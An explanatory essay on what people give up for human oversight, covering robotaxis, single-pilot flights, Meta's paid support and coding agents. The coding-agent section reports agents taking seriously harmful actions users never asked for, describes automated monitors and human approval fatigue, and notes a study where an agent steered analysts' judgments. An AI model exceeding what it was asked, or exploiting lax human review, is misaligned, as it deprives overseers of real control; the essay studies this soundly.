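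People who name safety as a concern may still be willing to ride in a driverless taxi. They might worry about a software failure but think it less likely than a tired driver's mistake.

Waymo's riders also give up less human involvement than the empty seat suggests. Remote staff advise a car when it asks for help with something confusing, such as a blocked road, and passengers can contact support during the trip. Riders who pay more for a Waymo are paying to have no human in the car, and nobody has offered them a cheaper version without the remote staff. (The staff mostly respond to requests, so a car that makes a mistake without detecting a problem may never ask for help.)

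### Flights with one pilot or none

Airline passengers seem much less willing to give up human pilots, judging by most Americans' answers in the YouGov poll. No airline sells tickets for a flight with one pilot or none, so nobody can check these answers against sales, and they may reflect hypothetical bias.

US and European rules require at least two pilots on an airliner. Manufacturers and regulators have considered letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rests. This was still a proposal in 2025, when the American pilots' union, ALPA, attacked it in *New Aeromedical Study Raises Critical Safety Concerns Over Proposed Reduced Crew Operations*.

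Lee, Kim and Sim (2019), in *Mode choice behavior analysis of air transport*, ran a choice experiment on airliners flown by a pilot on the ground. They found that airlines would have to charge less for these flights to compete with ordinary ones. A person would still fly the plane, so passengers wanted the discount because the pilot was not on board, not because the flight was automated. They may worry about losing the radio link, or they may trust a pilot more when the pilot's life is also at risk.

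The discount had to be larger for older people, women and frequent travellers. Frequent travellers have more experience of flying, but only with pilots on board, so this result can't show how passengers would feel after a few remotely piloted flights. Frequent travellers may also care less about the fare, for example because an employer buys the ticket, so it would take a bigger discount to make up for the same unease.

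*Experiencing Urban Air Mobility* (2023) cites research in which people preferred a human pilot even when the automated flight was cheaper. It also cites an experiment with a virtual passenger drone, in which having a pilot on board to supervise increased trust, especially among people who avoid risks.

Stewart and Harris (2019), in *Passenger Attitudes to Flying on a Single-Pilot Commercial Aircraft*, asked 18 people in British focus groups whether they would fly with one pilot. Nine said they would, six said they would not and three were unsure. Several said a cheaper ticket would persuade them, but one would "rather pay more and be super safe". The sample was small and 14 of the participants were women, so the split can't be generalised to the wider public.

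Many of the passengers' objections to flying with one pilot had little to do with automation. They worried that the only pilot might have a heart attack, be drunk or crash the plane deliberately. Every group brought up the Germanwings pilot who did this in 2015. For these passengers, the second pilot is there to oversee the first. Some felt better about having one pilot if someone on the ground could take control.

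Passengers who want a substantial discount to fly with one pilot are unlikely to get it, because removing the other pilot would save the airline too little. Stewart and Harris cite estimates that crew account for up to 13% of operating costs before fuel, and that pilots account for 67% of crew costs on an airliner with two pilots and three cabin crew. One pilot accounts for at most about 4.4% of those operating costs (half of 67% of 13%), or about $15 of the average return fare in 2017, which was $351. The real saving would be smaller, because fuel is a large part of the fare and the airline would presumably keep the better-paid captain. Passing on the whole saving would also leave the airline no better off.

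Pilots' unions have an obvious interest in the question, and their polls don't offer respondents a discount. *Passengers reject single-pilot flights*, from the Australian and International Pilots Association, reports that 89% of Australians would feel less safe with one pilot. In the same poll, according to Australian Aviation, 83% would be more reluctant to book. The poll didn't measure how many of them would still book to save $15.

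### Experience and safety records

Using driverless taxis seems to make people want a driver less. In the 2025 survey, people who had used Waymo mentioned safety, technical failure and hacking 8% to 15% less often than people who hadn't. But the difference is small, and the people who tried Waymo first were probably less anxious to begin with.

Obi (2026) also reports that 63% of respondents were comfortable with autonomous vehicles, up from 35% in spring 2025. Some of the rise may come from asking different people, since the first survey covered about 500 riders in three cities and the second covered 2,002 people in four states. Respondents to the second survey may also have had different cars in mind. More than half of those who had ridden in an autonomous vehicle said it was a Tesla robotaxi, which is hard to believe when Waymo had several times as many cars. Many may have been thinking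 of a private Tesla with a person at the wheel.

*Exploring the general acceptance factor for shared automated vehicles* describes European trials that mostly used small shuttles travelling at less than 21 km/h. Passengers on these shuttles learn little about how software handles city traffic, so such trials do little to build confidence.

Even regular Waymo riders can't tell from their own trips whether the cars are safer than human drivers. Waymo estimates that in 270 million driverless miles, to the end of June 2026, at least 841 fewer people were injured than if humans had been driving. That is one injury avoided for every 321,000 miles, or every 64,000 rides of five miles. Someone who rode twice a day would need almost 90 years to take that many. Ten uneventful trips may make riders comfortable, but riders learn almost nothing from them about whether the car is safer than a human driver.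 To judge that, they need the published safety record, which in this case comes from Waymo, the company selling the rides.

The safety record of airliners favours keeping two pilots, because fatal accidents are so rare that it would take many millions of flights to show that one pilot is as safe. Suppose airliners with two pilots have a fatal accident once in 5 million flights. By the statistical "rule of three", airliners with one pilot would have to complete about 15 million flights without a fatal accident before anyone could be 95% confident that they were at least as safe. Driverless cars are easier to judge because they only have to be safer than ordinary drivers, who crash often enough for a difference to show up within a few years.

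Willingness to fly without a pilot may be growing. Stewart and Harris cite a 2003 survey in which 10.5% of respondents were prepared to do it and a 2015 survey in which 34.8% were more likely than not to be willing. The two surveys worded the question differently, and none of the respondents can have tried it. Respondents in the later survey expected to see pilotless cargo planes fly safely for a long time first. Airlines might find that easier to arrange, since half of the 2003 respondents already accepted pilotless cargo planes.

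## Suspended accounts and customer service: human contact as a paid extra

Many Facebook and Instagram users look for a human only after they have lost their account, whereas airline passengers want a pilot in place before anything goes wrong. Meta, which owns both platforms, charges for access to a human.

Meta has no general phone line for the public. Subscribers to Meta Verified, a paid plan, get email and chat support. Meta directs everyone else to its help pages and, where available, its AI chatbot. Users in the European Union can also fill in a form, which produces an automated email and sometimes a case number.

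Some people paid for human help before Meta sold it. TechYes' *Meta facebook instagram account lockout support tools* (2021) describes an underground market in which people who claimed to have inside access at Meta charged to help restore accounts. Meta was then testing free help on a small scale, including live chat for people locked out of Facebook, according to Android Central's *Facebook tests live chat support for users locked out of their accounts*.

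Meta Verified followed in February 2023, at $11.99 a month on the web or $14.99 on a phone. It combined a blue badge, protection against impersonators and "direct access to customer support" (Mollman, *Mark Zuckerberg announces Meta Verified subscription service for Facebook and Instagram*, 2023). Meta promised "access to a real person for common account issues" (MacRumors, *Facebook Announces $12/Month 'Meta Verified' Subscription Service*, 2023). Subscribers also got more prominence in search and comments.

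In 2026 Meta began moving these features into a new set of plans called Meta One. The table shows what Meta lists for creators under Meta Verified and for creators and businesses under Meta One.

| Plan | Price per month | Access to a human agent |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Verified Standard | $14.99 | Chat or email at any hour |
| Meta Verified Plus | $49.99 | The same, with faster resolution |
| Meta Verified Premium | $149.99 | The same, plus phone calls on request |
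| Meta Verified Max | $499.99 | The same, plus monitoring of open cases |
| Meta One Essential | $14.99 | None listed |
| Meta One Advanced | $49.99 | One chat a month |
| Meta One Expert | Between Advanced and Max | Five chats or calls a month |
| Meta One Max | $499 | Unlimited chats, and calls on request |

The Next Web's *Meta is charging for its AI chatbot for the first time* and Hutchinson's (2026) *Meta launches Meta One for Business add-on packages* give the Meta One prices. Among the new plans, the cheapest with a human agent costs $49.99, more than three times the old phone price, and allows one conversation a month. The older plans offer less than they appear to, because Meta warns that agent support "may not be available to all subscribers at this time".

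Moving from Essential to Advanced costs an extra $35 a month, which also buys clickable links in posts, scheduling tools, audience data and another 3 terabytes of storage.

Subscriber numbers don't measure how many people are paying for human support. Meta One had reached 15 million subscriptions and trials by September 2026, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Meta rolls out paid AI subscriptions across its social apps*, but that includes plans from $2.99 a month that offer no human agent. For Meta Verified there are only outside estimates. Social Media Today first estimated about 3 million subscribers and later 7.2 million. It calculated the later figure by dividing the growth in Meta's "other" revenue since the launch, about $93 million a month, by an average price of $13. That figure is probably too high, because "other" revenue also includes what businesses pay to send messages on WhatsApp.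 Even 7.2 million would be about 0.2% of Meta's users, and many subscribers may have wanted the badge.

### What subscribers got

In 2025 Facebook and Instagram suspended many accounts whose owners said they had done nothing wrong. Perez (2025), in *Meta users say paying for Verified support has been useless*, reports that paying subscribers got little or no help. Manya Khurana, who had almost 12,000 followers and was about to start a small business on her account, opened five or six support requests. She said the agents were dismissive and closed the chat. Others described canned answers and waits of several hours. Meta acknowledged a technical error that had suspended Facebook Groups but did not explain the other suspensions.

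These complaints can't show how often paid support failed, because people who got their accounts back in a day had little reason to write to a reporter. Perez also found some evidence of users regaining access after weeks or months. But The Information had already reported similar frustration among early subscribers, and called human support "a key draw of the service".

The agents may have had too many cases or too little authority. An agent told one user that support requests had overloaded the company, but Perez couldn't confirm this. Hiring more agents would help if overload was the cause, but if agents could talk to customers and not restore their accounts, it would only add more nominal oversight.

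Meta has responded mainly with more automation. In *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025), Meta admits that its support "hasn't always met expectations" and announces a central support page and a test of an AI assistant. By March 2026 it was rolling the assistant out widely. The assistant is free, answers in under five seconds, and can reset passwords and show people how to appeal.

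Meta also says it disables fewer accounts by mistake and decides appeals faster, but gives no figures for either. It reports that the success rate for recovering hacked accounts in the US and Canada rose by more than 30% in relative terms, which could mean a rise from 30% to 39% or from 60% to 78%. A hacked account is also a different problem from a mistaken suspension. Many users remained unconvinced. Ammon News' *Meta centralizes Facebook and Instagram support, tests AI support assistant* describes people who suspected that no human was involved in either the mistake or the reply to their complaint, and some were suing.

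### Subscribing after losing the account

Nikolas Alvarez, another user quoted by Perez, bought Meta Verified through Facebook in April 2025 after Meta disabled his Instagram account. Three months later, he was still going back and forth with support. TechIssuesToday recommends the same tactic, calling the subscription possibly the best shot at getting a lost account back.

Waiting to buy support until something goes wrong can be sensible. Suppose an Instagram account is worth $20,000 to a small shop, and the owner thinks a human agent would raise her chance of recovering it by 10 percentage points. Once she is locked out, access to the agent is worth up to $2,000 to her (10% of $20,000). If the chance of a mistaken suspension is 1 in 500 a year, the same access is worth about $4 a year in advance, while Meta One Advanced costs $600 a year.

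The $2,000 depends on both how much the owner stands to lose and how much the agent helps. If the account were worth $500, she would pay at most $50 for the same agent. She would presumably pay as much for software that worked equally well. A jump in subscriptions after a wave of suspensions could therefore mean that Meta was making more mistakes, even if nobody had come to value humans more.

Meta's terms make it hard to buy help after an account is suspended. A Meta One subscriber's account must be "active and in good standing", and Meta tells subscribers who can't find their benefits to check that they are logged in to the subscribed account. Under Meta Verified, support covers only the subscribed profile, so subscribing with a Facebook profile doesn't entitle the buyer to help with a suspended Instagram profile. Some people who signed up during the 2025 suspensions ended up on a waiting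 list.

An insurer has good reason to refuse to cover a house that is already on fire, because otherwise nobody would pay before a fire. Meta may have the same reason for these conditions. Unlike the insurer, though, Meta caused some of its customers' problems through its own mistakes.

### Companies that replaced their agents

Most companies decide how many human agents to employ and have customers pay for them through the prices of their products and services, rather than charging separately for access to a human.

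Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known example of a company that cut back on human customer service and then partly reversed the decision. In February 2024 it announced that in its first month an AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer-service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year, or about $1.45 per conversation at 2.3 million conversations a month.

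In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much attention to cost had lowered the quality of service. The company began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. This shows that Klarna valued having some human agents available, but it doesn't show that the company regretted automating most of the work, since it kept the assistant.

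Klarna didn't offer customers a choice between an AI chat and a human one for $1.45 more. If it had, many would probably have chosen the AI for a simple refund question and paid for the human in a dispute over money. The comparison with Meta's $49.99 is also loose, because investigating a suspension may take an agent an hour, while answering a payment question takes a few minutes. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that Meta's price depends more on what desperate or business customers will pay than on what a chat costs.

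Commonwealth Bank of Australia changed course faster. In 2025 it announced it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an automated voice system, then reversed the decision within weeks and apologised to the staff. The union said calls had been increasing. If so, the bank needed the agents to handle the calls, whatever customers thought of talking to a machine.

Several American airlines have charged around $25 to book a ticket by phone, with no such fee for booking online. A traveller who books online values an agent's help with that trip at less than $25. But some travellers may pay the fee because the website can't handle their booking, so phone sales reflect the website's limits as well as the appeal of a human.

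### Hanging up, or waiting for a person

A field experiment gives better evidence of how customers react to a machine. In 2019 the marketing researcher Xueming Luo and colleagues reported on more than 6,200 customers of a Chinese financial company who received sales calls from either a chatbot or an employee. The chatbot sold as much as skilled employees when it didn't reveal that it was a chatbot, but purchases fell by about 80% when it revealed this at the start of the call.

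The customers were offered the same product either way, so their dislike of the chatbot affected what they bought. But customers lose very little by ending a sales call. A customer whose card has stopped working abroad has a much stronger reason to keep talking to the chatbot.

Customers who need help often give up time to reach a human. Suppose a chatbot takes two minutes and solves 60% of problems, while the wait for an agent is ten minutes. Trying the chatbot first takes six minutes on average (2 + 40% of 10), so going straight to the queue takes four minutes longer. At $20 an hour, that time is worth about $1.30.

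In laboratory experiments with choices like this, Evgeny Kagan and colleagues found that people used the chatbot less than they would have if they had only wanted to save time, partly because they disliked a process whose first stage might fail and send them to a second. A receptionist who can solve only some problems causes the same annoyance, so some customers who demand a human straight away may actually want someone who can solve their problem.

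### Laws on reaching a person

The EU's Digital Services Act already gives users of large platforms some of what Meta sells. Platforms must let users contest a suspension free of charge for at least six months, and qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint. Platforms must also provide a point of contact that doesn't rely solely on automated tools. For a suspended user, the free appeal may be worth more than paying a monthly fee to chat with an agent who can't change the outcome.

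If the appeal fails, she can take the case to an independent dispute body for free or for a nominal fee. The platform pays the body's fees if she wins, and she doesn't have to repay the platform's costs if she loses, unless she clearly acted in bad faith.

Other laws cover ordinary customer service. EU consumer law bars companies from charging more than the basic phone rate when customers call about something they have already bought. Since June 2026, EU rules on financial services sold at a distance have let consumers ask for a human when a company uses a chatbot or automated adviser. Spain went further in December 2025 with a law that requires large companies to let customers speak to a person on request and sets a target of three minutes for answering most calls. In the United States, the Keep Call Centers in America Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would require companies to tell customers when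 they are talking to AI and transfer them to a human in the US on request.

These rules make the company pay at first, but it can pass the cost on to customers. If one customer in 200 needs a human each year and each case costs $10, charging every customer 5 cents a year would cover it. Most people would barely notice, and the few who need help wouldn't face a $50 bill just after losing their account. The cost rises quickly if a free service attracts calls that software could have handled. A company can also comply cheaply by hiring agents who have no power to fix anything.

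### Does charging make free help worse?

The case for paid access is that billions of people use Facebook and Instagram for free, and a company can't offer all of them a personal agent at no charge. A price directs scarce staff to the people with the most at stake, such as a shop owner who loses sales every day her account is suspended. Her payments may also fund agents Meta would not otherwise hire, since its earlier free chat was only a small test.

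But the price favours people with money as well as people with a lot to lose. A student who has lost ten years of photographs might care as much as the shop owner but be unable to spend $50, so she would depend on the free appeal working.

Selling human help also gives Meta a reason to neglect that appeal, because fewer people will pay for an agent if they can get a mistake corrected for free. Meta's revenue was about $200 billion in 2025, or roughly $55 for each of its 3.6 billion daily users. A locked-out user who buys one month of Advanced therefore brings in nearly as much as an average user in a year.

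Meta seems unlikely to suspend accounts in order to sell support, because the incentive looks weak for the company as a whole. If a million people a year bought one month of Advanced to recover an account, Meta would earn $50 million, or 0.025% of its revenue, and it would lose advertising income and goodwill from those who gave up. The money could still influence a manager deciding whether to hire more staff for free appeals or offer appeals only to subscribers.

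Meta's recent decisions fit both views. It has invested in free automated help, which should reduce demand for paid agents, but it has also moved human chat into a more expensive plan. It would be easier to tell whether free users are getting worse treatment if Meta published appeal success rates and waiting times for subscribers and non-subscribers.

Meta could also refund the subscription whenever an agent finds that a suspension was a mistake. It would then earn nothing from correcting its errors, and people who were sure they had followed the rules would risk less by paying. But somebody other than the agent's employer would have to decide on refunds, or Meta would save money each time an agent upheld a wrongful suspension.

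## Coding agents: paying for oversight with attention

Meta's subscribers pay for somebody else to look at their case. Programmers who use coding agents can check the software's actions themselves for free, but doing so takes attention. Their behaviour shows what happens to human oversight when its only drawback is inconvenience.

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out a programming task from a written request. A programmer might ask it to find out why a web page loads slowly and fix it. The agent then reads files, changes code, runs tests and tries again if they fail. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are popular examples.

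Some of a coding agent's actions can do harm that doesn't show up in the finished code, such as deleting data. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code in manual mode therefore stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network, and asks the user to allow or refuse the proposed action. To decide well, the user has to understand the action, judge whether the task needs it and consider whether they could undo it.

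Manual mode was the default until August 2026. It's close to what people ask for in polls, since the software can't do much without a person's approval.

### What users do with the prompts

In early 2026, Anthropic reported that new users turned off approval prompts altogether in about 20% of sessions. Among people with hundreds of sessions behind them, the share was over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. (A turn is the work the agent does between one instruction and the next.)

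By August, Claude Code users were approving 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They started 25% of interactive sessions with the prompts bypassed. About half of command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules covered almost any command. But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented.

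A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If one prompt in 1,000 were for something harmful, a user who read every prompt carefully and refused only the harmful ones would approve 99.9%. Bypassing the prompts can also be sensible on an isolated machine where mistakes can't spread, and Anthropic recommends it only there.

Users' own accounts are more worrying. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% that they skimmed them and 20.6% that they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that the prompts defeated the point of being faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

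OpenAI has seen the same thing. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that frustrated Codex users give the agent full access or write very broad rules. Even within OpenAI, where users presumably know the risks better than most, a sizable minority had allowed every command that begins with "python".

### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

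Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to find out whether people would notice a bad command. The testers did coding work in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran.

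Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Anthropic's automated check, in which a separate AI model reviews the agent's actions, blocked 89% of the same commands. The table shows how often the testers and the check agreed.

| | Automated check blocked the command | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers therefore added very little to the automated check. Stopping every command that either of them objected to would have raised the share from 89.0% to 89.6%.

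Testers also got worse during a session, stopping about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of that drop may occur because testers who approve everything without reading get through more prompts, so they make up more of the group that reaches 50. But the drop also fits what Salerno and colleagues' respondents said about themselves.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose. A programmer whose own database was at risk would probably look harder. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated tend to be more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was choosing a new default and benefits when customers leave its agents running for longer. I doubt these problems account for the whole gap. Even if programmers did four times as well on their own projects, they would stop only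 about 54% of the commands.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. These users did have something to lose, but they had also chosen their own settings. If they kept manual approval for their riskiest work, the comparison would make manual approval look worse than it is.

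### What 100 prompts a day cost

Anthropic estimates that the prompts present developers with dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. A programmer who gets 100 prompts a day and spends 10 seconds on each would spend about 17 minutes a day checking them. If the programmer's time is worth $60 an hour, this checking costs about $17 a day, or $350 over a month of 21 working days.

Ten seconds per prompt seems about right for a brief look. In an experiment with people outside the software industry, one group took an average of 142 seconds to answer 18 prompts, or about 8 seconds each (Yan, 2026, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*). At 100 prompts a day, reading each one carefully for 30 seconds would take 50 minutes. Clicking without reading might take two seconds per prompt, or just over three minutes a day, so a user in a hurry can keep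 the prompts on but provide oversight in name only.

Programmers can lose more time to broken concentration than to reading the prompts. Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). Over a five-day week, a user who gets 100 prompts a day would see one about every two and a half minutes. If one prompt in ten makes the programmer lose their place, and finding it again takes two minutes, that adds another 20 minutes a day.

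A programmer who ignores an agent's prompts in order to concentrate leaves the agent idle. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that human attention had become the bottleneck at the company. Even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents wrote. Hochstein (2026) notes in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the agents there spend more time waiting for people than working.

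Waiting may explain why the gain from dropping manual approval looks so large. Among Anthropic's business customers, people who use the automated check complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase). If the check caused the whole difference, going back to manual approval would reduce their output by a fifth, far more than losing 17 minutes of an eight-hour day would. But the most productive programmers may have been the first to adopt the check.

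The tester study allows a rough estimate of how much attention it takes to stop a dangerous command. Suppose again that one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. A programmer who spends 10 seconds on each prompt spends 2.8 hours reviewing for each dangerous command that appears. If the programmer stops 13.6% of them, as the testers did, stopping one takes about 20 hours of attention, worth $1,200. If an automated check is already running and the person catches only what it misses, stopping one more takes about 490 hours, or $29,000. This second estimate is very uncertain because it is based on six commands.

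Few programmers would pay $29,000 to prevent an error in a hobby project, but a mistake in a live system with many customers could easily cost more. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to such systems.

### From asking first to asking rarely

The automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, began as an optional preview. It allows actions it judges safe and blocks risky ones. When an action is blocked, the agent tries another approach or asks the user. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of manual prompts and presented auto mode as a middle ground between manual review and no checks.

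Users who turned it on in the first months paid for the small amount of extra computing it needed, while manual approval and bypassing the prompts were both free. Those who chose it over manual approval therefore had a slightly negative human premium, while those who chose it over bypassing the prompts were paying for automated oversight.

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging Claude Code users on its individual and team plans for the extra computing, and on 14 August it made auto mode the default for their new sessions. Users who had already set a different default kept it, and large organisations and API customers still had to opt in. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. In current versions of Claude Code, terminal and VS Code sessions normally start in auto mode on every plan.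 Users can return to manual approval with a keyboard shortcut, and companies can set the mode for all their staff.

Before August, users had to change a setting to get rid of the prompts, so those who did clearly preferred to work without them. Now the prompts are off by default, and staying in auto mode is weaker evidence of a preference because many people never change the default. Users who switch back to manual approval show that they will give up time for it.

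### Less oversight, or oversight of bigger decisions

Programmers who stop reading prompts may be saving their attention for fewer, more important decisions rather than abandoning oversight. The fact that they reject 39% of plans suggests this. So does Anthropic's analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, in which users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it.

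Programmers also say they like to work this way. Of 21 experienced users surveyed for *Hedwig* (2026), a study of how much freedom to give coding agents, 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) found that 65% of 203 surveyed developers stepped in when the agent misunderstood the task, compared with 34% when it was about to run a risky command.

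The rise in interruptions is harder to interpret, because experienced users may interrupt more without checking more overall. A user who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing it, but a user who has turned off the approval prompts can only interrupt.

Keeping control of what the agent builds is also different from preventing harm. Rejecting a plan because it includes an unwanted feature doesn't stop a command that deletes the wrong files. Wu and colleagues' results on preventing harm are discouraging. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who gave the agent more freedom didn't make up for it with closer checks or more safeguards.

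Developers who knew about the risks didn't review more closely either. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents, which matters because heavy users probably hear about more incidents and also get more prompts.

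Asking people less often doesn't guarantee that they will be more attentive when asked. In Yan's experiment, 113 people supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of errands. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of those seven. That's far better than Anthropic's testers did, perhaps because there were only 18 prompts, all in plain language.

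Another group first set rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. They then saw about 11 prompts each instead of 18, but approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about. The share of excessive actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who reviewed every action individually.

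People may have less control over even the important decisions than they seem to. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 professional analysts evaluate a policy with a coding agent. At each of four points in the analysis, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. Both options were reasonable, so the analysts weren't missing errors, but analysts who want to supply the judgment while the agent does the work often supply less judgment than they think.

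When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more freedom, more than half of the answers were clear limits on the agent, being able to see what it does, or being able to undo its mistakes. These developers want oversight to prevent damage. Someone who wants a human to decide on parole because they find a machine's decision degrading wouldn't be satisfied by being able to reverse it, so programmers' behaviour is a poor guide to what that person would give up for a human decision.

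The programmer who spends attention on oversight is often not the person who would suffer from a mistake. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65 developers worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of the seven types of action, they reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did. A patient who depends on such a system might gladly pay for those 17 minutes a day but never sees the approval prompt.

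## How far survey answers predict payment

Programmers show how much they value oversight each time they read or skip a prompt. Patients, defendants and visa applicants mostly can't show this because nobody offers them a human decision at a price, so researchers rely on what people say they would pay. Economists have compared such statements with real payments since the 1970s, for goods ranging from strawberries to hunting permits. In most of these comparisons, people overstated what they would pay, but the size of the overstatement varied widely.

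### The size of the gap

The usual measure of hypothetical bias is the ratio of stated to real payment. If people say they would pay $30 for something and pay only $20 when they can actually buy it, the ratio is 1.5.

List and Gallet (2001), in *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?*, combined 29 experiments and found an average ratio of hypothetical to actual value of about 3. Murphy, Allen and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, included only studies that used the same method for the hypothetical and the real payment, which left 28 studies with 83 comparisons. Most comparisons showed a modest overstatement, with a median ratio of 1.35, but ten extreme results averaging 10.3 raised the mean to 2.60. The other 73 averaged 1.54. Murphy and colleagues could not find what the extreme results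 had in common.

Larger reviews give different estimates of how much people overstate what they would pay. *Understanding hypothetical bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) covered 131 studies, and *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to* (Crane, 2018) gives their average ratio of stated to actual payment as almost 2. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) covered 77 studies, only of goods and services that people buy for themselves. People overstated by an average of 21%, and by more for expensive products and for specialty goods, which take more effort to choose.

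The type of good probably explains part of the disagreement. List and Gallet found more overstatement for public goods, such as a cleaner environment, which people enjoy whether or not they pay. Murphy and colleagues' results depended on how they set up the analysis. Experiments that tested public and private goods side by side give clearer evidence. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, 2021) describes one in which people valued a private good about equally whether or not the payment was real, but overstated what they would pay to plant trees in public spaces. In another, people overstated their support for a wildlife campaign but not the value of a voucher.

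Human oversight can be either type of good. A tax expert's review of one customer's return is a private service. Having a human judge in every bail hearing is closer to a public good, and it is also a moral cause, like the wildlife campaign. People therefore probably overstate what they would sacrifice for human judges more than what they would pay for human help with their own affairs.

### Why people overstate

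The simplest reason is that survey respondents don't have to pay the amount they name. Someone with $40 left at the end of the month can say she would pay $60 for a human to review her loan application, even though she doesn't have the money. Schmidt and Bijmolt expected this to matter more for expensive products, since most people can afford cheap ones. The larger bias for expensive products fits that explanation.

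People also like to give answers that reflect well on them. A respondent who chooses the human judge can feel that she is standing up for fair treatment without having to pay anything. Others answer strategically. Haghani and colleagues point out in the second part of their review that people may understate what they would pay if they think a company is setting a price, and may overstate it if they want a public service to be provided.

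Many people don't know what they would pay. *Correcting for Starting Point Bias in the Elicitation of Willingness to Pay* (Burone and Leitner, 2025) reports a survey of Spanish adults on how much of their monthly spending they would give up for perfect health. Respondents first said whether they would accept a cut of 12.5%, 25% or 50%, chosen at random. After a second yes-or-no question, they named the largest cut they would accept. A higher first figure raised the final answers by roughly 30% to 40% of the increase, although that figure contained no information about their health. Nearly a third named an amount outside the range implied by their two earlier answers.

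If people are this unsure about their own health, they are unlikely to have a settled price for a human to check an algorithm. Few have had software refuse them parole. Haghani and colleagues suggest surveying people about self-driving cars right after a test drive, while the experience is fresh. A researcher could ask people about human review just after a chatbot has rejected their real complaint, though they might then offer more than they would on an ordinary day.

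### When choice experiments predict well

Some survey experiments match real behaviour closely. Bogiatzis-Gibbons cites a Swiss study from 2015 as a reason to trust them. Some Swiss municipalities used to let residents vote on individual immigrants' applications for citizenship. Jens Hainmueller and colleagues asked Swiss survey respondents to choose between fictional applicants, and compared the results with the real votes. In the version of the survey that matched the votes most closely, features such as country of origin affected the choices almost as much as they had in the votes.

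This is encouraging for the studies of bail, loans and hiring, which also asked people to choose between two described options. But the Swiss voters weren't paying for anything, and surveys are much less reliable at predicting whether people will buy something at all. In 2018 Matthew Quaife and colleagues pooled a handful of studies that compared choice experiments about health with what the same people later did. The experiments correctly identified 88% of those who took up a treatment or service, but only 34% of those who didn't. If 40 out of 100 people took up a service, an experiment with that record would correctly identify about 35 of them but wrongly count about 40 of the other 60, so it would predict 75 users instead of 40.

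Haghani and colleagues found the same pattern across the 57 studies they reviewed. Many of the studies overstated how many people would buy a product, or how much they would pay for it in total, but got the trade-offs between its features about right. The review found little bias in many health experiments, but substantial bias in most of those on consumer goods and transport. This gives some support to the stated prices for doctors, but many of the health studies compared answers with people's own reports of what they had done, and people can misremember their behaviour or make it sound better than it was. Only seven of the 57 studies used choices by people who didn't know they were being observed.

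Accurate answers also depend on respondents believing that their answers matter. Haghani and colleagues cite field experiments in which people answered truthfully about public goods as long as they believed they had more than a weak chance of influencing policy. A city that asks residents about human review of parking fines should therefore get more accurate answers if the council has promised to act on the results.

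Even if people overstate what they would pay for a whole service, they may not overstate the human premium. Suppose people say they would pay $150 for tax software with an expert and $90 for the software alone. If they overstate both by $30, they would really pay $120 and $60, and the stated premium of $60 is correct. If they overstate both by 50%, they would really pay $100 and $60, and the premium is $40. If they would really pay $90 for the software but only $100 for the version with an expert, the premium is $10.

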